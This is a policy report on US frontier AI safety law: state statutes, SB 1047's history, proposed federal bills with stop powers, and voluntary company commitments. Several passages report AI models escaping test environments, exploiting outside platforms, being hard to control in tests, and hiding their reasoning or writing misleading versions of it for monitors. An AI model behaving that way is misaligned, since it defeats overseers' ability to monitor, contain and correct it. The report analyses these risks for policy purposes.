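New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The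 amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

New York still goes further than California in some ways. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules requiring more disclosure, and large developers pay for its work.

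Illinois has added a yearly outside audit. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on company premises and can restrict its notes. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, with sensitive details redacted, and send the state a copy.

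The audit checks whether companies follow "their own standards", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An auditor who found that a company had skipped a promised test of a model's hacking ability would have to report it, but could not fail a company for using a test the auditor thought was far too easy.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
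|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
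| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Special whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None | For staff who handle safety risks |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
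| First public summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power to block a model for safety reasons | No | No | No |

Under all three laws, if federal reporting rules become at least as strict as the state's, the state can let developers follow those instead. Illinois would also require the federal rules to include equivalent outside audits. This fits the report by California's expert group, which called for state policies that "maintain critical pathways for federal action", as quoted by Government Technology.

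### Can a state block a dangerous model?

None of the three laws lets an official stop a developer from training or releasing a model because it is unsafe. The closest provision is the registration rule in New York and Illinois, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement and pays a fee. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and anything else the state asks for, but neither law lets the office reject it because the model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid fees.

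New York came closer to setting a real limit. Its legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that rule.

The laws also set no maximum level of risk, don't require outsiders to test a model before release, and don't make developers carry insurance or compensate victims. An attorney general who feared a disaster could still seek a court order under older laws, such as public nuisance law, and might get some of the evidence through the new laws.

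The duties apply before any harm occurs, but the main sanction is a small fine afterwards. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the damage from an incident that just meets the $1 billion threshold. Such penalties might persuade a company to file its reports on time, but they can do little to deter it from taking a risk that could earn it billions.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

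California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep a "kill switch", controlled by the developer rather than the state, that could shut the models down promptly.

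SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. The attorney general could have sought damages and court orders against developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing to train a model would have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

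Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used for risky work. He feared it would give the public false confidence. He also asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise the state on frontier AI.

Wiener started again in 2025 with a bill that kept two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how he added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports in July, a month after the experts had recommended transparency. He did not bring back the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases or the attorney general's right to claim damages.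 *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the new bill further. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Legislators echoed the old duty of care in SB 53's introductory findings, writing that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the binding part of the law contains no such duty.

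### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's experts published in June 2025, based its principles on "trust but verify". Developers would design their own safeguards, but the state would need ways to check what they say, because they have reasons to play down bad news. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* lists the main checks: public disclosure of risks, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers, and an incident registry like those for aviation and medicines.

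Supporters of this approach want to escape what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may commit the state to rules that don't work, but if they wait, a disaster may come first. The California State Assembly raised the same dilemma in its analysis of SB 53, citing the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Requiring disclosure seems to reduce the problem, because information about dangerous abilities and accidents will be useful whether strict rules or hardly any turn out to be right.

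SB 53, however, relies more on developers' own reports than on outside checks. California officials receive summaries and incident reports, and may hear from whistleblowers, but the law gives them no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. A developer that lies can face a penalty if someone finds out. California has since passed SB 813, which provides for voluntary audits, and AB 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 but doesn't require developers to hire them. Connecticut and Virginia have passed similar laws on independent verification, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

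### Does disclosure change anything without a safety standard?

Critics object that a company can satisfy SB 53 and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer's framework allows release unless a model can guide a beginner through making a virus, and tests show that its model can't help a beginner but would help a biology student. If the developer publishes an honest summary and releases the model, it has followed its framework. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a test, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A careful reader of the transparency report might notice the missing test, but only after the model was on sale.

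Disclosure might also reveal a danger that nobody has the power to stop. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that officials need legal authority to respond if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen, and that SB 53 doesn't provide it.

The main defense of requiring disclosure instead of setting safety standards is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, value SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. A standard written in 2024 might have required tests that are now too easy for every leading model. Mandated disclosure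 also has some force, because a company can face a penalty for breaking a promise in its framework, whereas it could quietly drop a voluntary one. Victims might also use the disclosed documents in a negligence case to show what the company knew.

This reply is convincing for dangers that give plenty of warning, because legislators can watch the incident reports and tighten the rules as accidents become more common. It is weaker for tail risks, where years of reassuring reports might come before the first disaster, and it also depends on somebody acting on the evidence.

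California may soon do so. In November 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond it. Under the recommendations, described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, it could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help. Hochul has suggested that New York could require a "kill switch" too, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

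Supporters of "evidence first" can fairly cite this change as a sign that their method works. But the announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. California's first public summary of incidents under SB 53 wasn't due until January. So some of the most persuasive evidence came from accidents that companies disclosed themselves, of a kind that SB 53 may not require them to report.

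The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but a California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause could bring it into force sooner, but that requires a two-thirds vote, and Moses expects AI companies to resist any power for the state to shut down their models.

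## The case for a federal regulator that can act before harm

Supporters of a federal regulator want it to have the power to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, as Newsom has proposed for California. Members of Congress wrote several bills in 2026 that would give a federal agency some version of this power, but Congress had passed none by early December.

### The argument for prevention

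The argument begins with harm that nobody can undo. A court can make a developer pay for a ruined computer network, but it can't bring back people who died in an epidemic. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A mistaken delay is usually easier to fix, because the regulator can lift its order and the company can then release the model.

Suppose holding a model back for a month would cost $5 billion, and repairs made in that month would prevent a possible $1 trillion disaster. Waiting is worthwhile for society on average if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5 percent ($5 billion ÷ $1 trillion). But a company worth $50 billion can lose only that much, so if it bore the whole cost of the delay, it would gain from waiting only if the chance was above 10 percent. Between 0.5 and 10 percent, the company does better by releasing the model, even though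 society would be better off if it waited.

Supporters of a federal regulator conclude that someone other than the company has to make safety decisions. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

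The regulator would have to be federal because a state can keep a model off its own market but has little control over a data centre elsewhere. A federal order would bind a developer anywhere in the country. Federal officials can also use classified information. Federal law restricts access to nuclear weapon designs, so a state auditor generally couldn't check whether a model had given a would-be bomb maker the right answer.

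Money is a less convincing reason for making the regulator federal, because California could also afford $100 million a year. That is how much one draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise for the federal testing centre each year from 2027 to 2029, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Leaving aside the costs to companies, that budget would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000.

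### What the bills would let the government do

The main proposals differ most in whether officials could stop a model, and on what grounds.

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | None on safety grounds | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | In House committees since July |
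| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models | Summary published in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power over serious and immediate dangers | Discussion draft, December |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | New Senate bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Pitched privately to Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outright ban | Introduced in September |

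### Disclosure and audits

Trahan wrote the Great American AI Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded her to support the bill, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The draft would turn much of California's SB 53 into national law, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

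It would also require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the testing centre. Auditors in Illinois check only whether a company follows its own framework, but these auditors would also judge whether the framework was good enough. An auditor that did poor work could lose its licence, but victims couldn't sue it over harm from a model it had audited.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it didn't do enough to keep Americans safe, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would give no official the power to stop a model that an auditor found to be dangerous.

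### Corrective orders and emergency stops

Obernolte and Trahan added that power seven weeks later in the FRONTIER Act. According to Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, one of the act's Republican sponsors, said an advanced model had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office, sets out how a stop would work. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

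An order could restrict a model without stopping it altogether, and would have to state what the company must do to have the order lifted. The Secretary might, for example, let a developer keep testing a model on computers with no internet connection until it had repaired the containment. Orders could cover training and internal use as well as release, which matters because the escapes Anthropic has disclosed happened during testing.

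A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for a single violation would reach $900 million after 90 days, which is less than 0.1 percent of the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. Executives might worry more about the criminal penalties for wilful violations.

The bill would also close two gaps in the state laws. Its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt. The bill uses spending as well as revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties, so a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million would have to publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit.

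The word "imminent" could be a serious weakness, however. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. In the example above, a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would be well worth delaying, but a judge might not consider the disaster impending. Verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a better test for tail risks. But the July summary mentions only a duty for developers to hire a verifier, not a duty to pass the assessment.

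Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare it with the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills and consider it the least prescriptive of the three. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, which the July version of Trahan's bill would not have done.

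The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their outline calls for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office. They released a full draft on 2 December, and Hashim and colleagues rank the act and MONITOR as the strongest bills so far.

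Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is much more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so help with a nuclear or chemical weapon would apparently not count. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

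The government would also have to prove the danger in court first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would act first and the company could then challenge the order. Going to court first protects a company from a foolish or vindictive official, but a model already copying itself onto other computers could do a lot of damage before the court ruled.

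Senators have also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask a developer, before any emergency, to prove that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then find weak safeguards without having to show that a disaster was close.

### Compulsory testing and licensing

Under an emergency power, a developer can release its model unless the government finds a danger in time, but under a licensing system it has to wait for approval. The difference matters most when officials are short of staff or the evidence is unclear, because models would then be released under an emergency power but delayed under a licensing system.

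Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Legislators then mostly settled on published safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has now revived the idea of licensing in the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

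Licensing would catch dangers that a developer had missed or played down, if a test could reveal them. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much risk to allow, because demanding proof would mean approving none of these models. A licence for release would also come too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use.

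Congress could instead make testing compulsory but leave the release decision to the company. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require tests of the most advanced models in a secure environment before deployment, according to his office (2026). King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes a bill under which developers would hand over a model's weights and the software to run it, and the NSA would have 21 days to test it. The developer could release the model even if the NSA hadn't finished.

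On 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the 2026 accord, one senator blocked a bill for mandatory review by objecting to passing it without a formal vote. The Senate can pass a bill that way only if every senator consents. Supporters can still pursue the bill, but they need floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate.

### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders recently declared AI a national emergency.

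The best argument for a ban is that licensing works only if examiners understand the models they test. A model much more capable than its testers might behave well until they approved it. If no test could rule this out, a licence would give false comfort, and it would be safer not to build the model.

But a ban would prevent the benefits of such models as well as the dangers, and an American ban would not bind Chinese developers. Such a ban would also be hard to define, since a list of precursor traits could cover useful systems people already rely on, as Reason's title suggests. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Even that ban would have to distinguish a model that helps programmers write code from one that designs its own successor.

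### Would the regulator be any good?

Critics who fear capture can point out that most of these bills would let developers choose their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would guard against this by licensing verifiers and having the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on their independence. This might expose verifiers who are too close to developers, but it would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

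Political control is a bigger worry. The President can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary would also appoint the official who writes the rules. A president could pressure the Secretary to suspend a critic's model or to leave a donor's model alone.

Supporters can reply that the government already exerts this kind of pressure, with no statute to limit it. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about "unpredictable oversight" of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic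 risk. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and a federal court could then review it.

These are good protections against a wrongful order, but they do nothing about a Secretary who wrongly leaves a dangerous model alone. The July summary includes no way for outsiders to force a decision. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the Secretary to respond in writing to every warning from a verifier and to send Congress a copy.

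The government may also lack the expertise to use its powers well, as the state of its testing centre suggests. The Great American AI Act would let the centre charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The centre's $100 million a year is still tiny beside the $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. A small expert team could check a handful of developers, but it would struggle if companies hired away its best people.

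Writing rules also takes time. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises how quickly Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into a bill, but writing the rules would be slower because officials have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. An emergency power is useful partly because it can address dangers the rules don't mention. The bill's coverage could still become outdated, because its summary says officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but mentions no power to lower them if smaller models become dangerous.

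### What the midterms change

From January 2027 Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both chambers and decide which bills get hearings and votes. The main committee for the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is House Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan sits on that committee and will be in its majority, which should help if she reintroduces the bill.

Democrats will also be able to subpoena companies and officials without Trump's agreement. A committee could demand test results a developer had kept private, or ask why the testing centre stopped publishing its research. It could act before an accident, although it couldn't order a company to hold back a model. Congress also controls the centre's budget, and Trump needs spending bills to keep the government running, which gives Democrats something to bargain with.

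Investors seem to expect the election to matter. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, though fears about data centre restrictions may explain part of the fall. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, although supporters of guardrails may disagree about licensing or a ban.

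Trump still runs the executive branch after the election, and his appointees will lead the Commerce Department until January 2029, so they would be the first to use any new power. He can also veto a bill. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate on an ordinary bill. Some budget bills need only a simple majority, but Senate rules keep out provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending, which would probably exclude a licensing scheme.

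Some Republicans will therefore probably help write any law that passes. In September Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats might win enough Republican votes, but it would not let a regulator act when a model escapes its developer's control.

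## Do companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

Until Congress gives someone the power to stop a dangerous model, the public depends heavily on developers keeping their safety promises. Their record since 2023 is mixed. The leading companies have kept most of the promises that outsiders can check. But they have published much less about how they protect their models from theft, and several have weakened promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

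### What the 2023 commitments asked for

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using outside testers as well as staff.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with one another.
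3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from intruders and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish each model's abilities, limits and suitable uses.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public understand the technology.

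The promises covered only future models. The July version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump did not cancel them when he revoked Biden's order, but neither president set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

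### How companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the test required. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

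The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies closest to the frontier did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

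The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This gap is serious because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. But some of the zeros mean little. Meta, for example, was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect.

A zero can also mean that a company did the work without disclosing it. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of a security system could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three tests on weight security, so others could probably reveal more without harm.

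Some high scores are too generous. Watermarking had the best average, 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from investigators. Every test counts equally, so a company could fail all three tests on securing its model weights and still score 90 percent.

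The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because of its promise. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing private information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

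### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade developers, with an A worth 4.0. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76 in July 2025. A year later they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI got an F. The institute changed some indicators between the two editions, so the small improvements may not be real.

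These grades cover more than kept promises, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a bad mark on "existential safety". No company did better than D+ in that category in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025), the December 2025 edition found that no company had a plan for making superintelligence safe. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral.

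The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers can check this by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies, without relying on the institute's grades.

### Promises kept, delayed and rewritten

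Anthropic kept a demanding promise in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but it applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

Other companies were late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental, although anyone could already use the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework. It issued a draft in February 2025, said a final version would follow within three months, and published one in August.

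In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible after both its leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

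Companies have also changed what they promise. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the decision, and would still keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had promised not to train more dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop while competitors kept going. The company also promised more frequent public reports on risk.

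This explanation is partly reasonable, because the public may be no safer if one careful company stops and three careless ones continue. But the exceptions make the promises weakest when the pressure to break them is greatest. If a rival released a dangerous model and took the lead, OpenAI could relax its safeguards because the rival had none, and Anthropic would no longer have to delay because it was no longer ahead.

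### The 2026 accord

The White House accord of September 2026 might have solved this problem by binding competitors together. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner a week earlier. He then circulated a draft, and six companies agreed to it at a White House lunch. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) notes that the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon also attended, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments and scored well in the study by Wang and colleagues.

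The text is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its four commitments are internal monitoring, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The monitoring should cover dangers from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and companies should make sure their models do not break into other systems. The board committee should make sure the company fixes the faults its auditors find.

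The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, Mascellino reports. In December they accepted their first deadlines, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
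| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last item is less firm than the others. The companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord has no enforcer and no penalties, so the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies can't fine a company that misses them. It sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of its four commitments requires a company to publish the result. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before settling the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check.

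It will be hard to tell what the accord has changed, because the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The day before the signing, for instance, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said in the same article that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

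The accord's supporters can reply that voluntary promises may later become law. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the building blocks of a national system. California has already made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, after several developers had published them voluntarily.

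### What employees fear

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

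The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't tell us what most staff at two large companies think. Still, they know things that no outside scorecard measures. Mills also reports that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a company could follow its testing policy exactly and still get a false result.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

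Anthropic is right about this, which makes the low scores for protecting model weights more worrying. If companies keep their best models to themselves, customers and independent researchers can't test them, and promises about public releases matter less. The danger shifts towards theft, escape and misuse by staff. But the accord covers training, so its auditors could examine models that the public never sees.

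### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later started Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles that every member had to adopt. In the programme's first years, the association did not require outside inspection and had no effective way to punish members that ignored the principles.

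Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing toxic emissions at members' factories with those at other chemical companies' factories, allowing for each factory's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

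King and Lenox suggest that the programme attracted companies that wanted to benefit from its reputation without paying for improvements. The study measured emissions, not accidents, so members might have become better at preventing disasters without this showing in the results. Still, the results give little support to the idea that joining a scheme makes a company more careful. The association later required outside certification.

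The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each plant regularly and grade it. The institute keeps the grades from the public but announces them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the executives cared about each other's plants because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

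Embarrassment did not always get companies to improve. The institute complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left. The industry's safety record improved greatly over these years, but it is hard to separate the institute's influence from the commission's.

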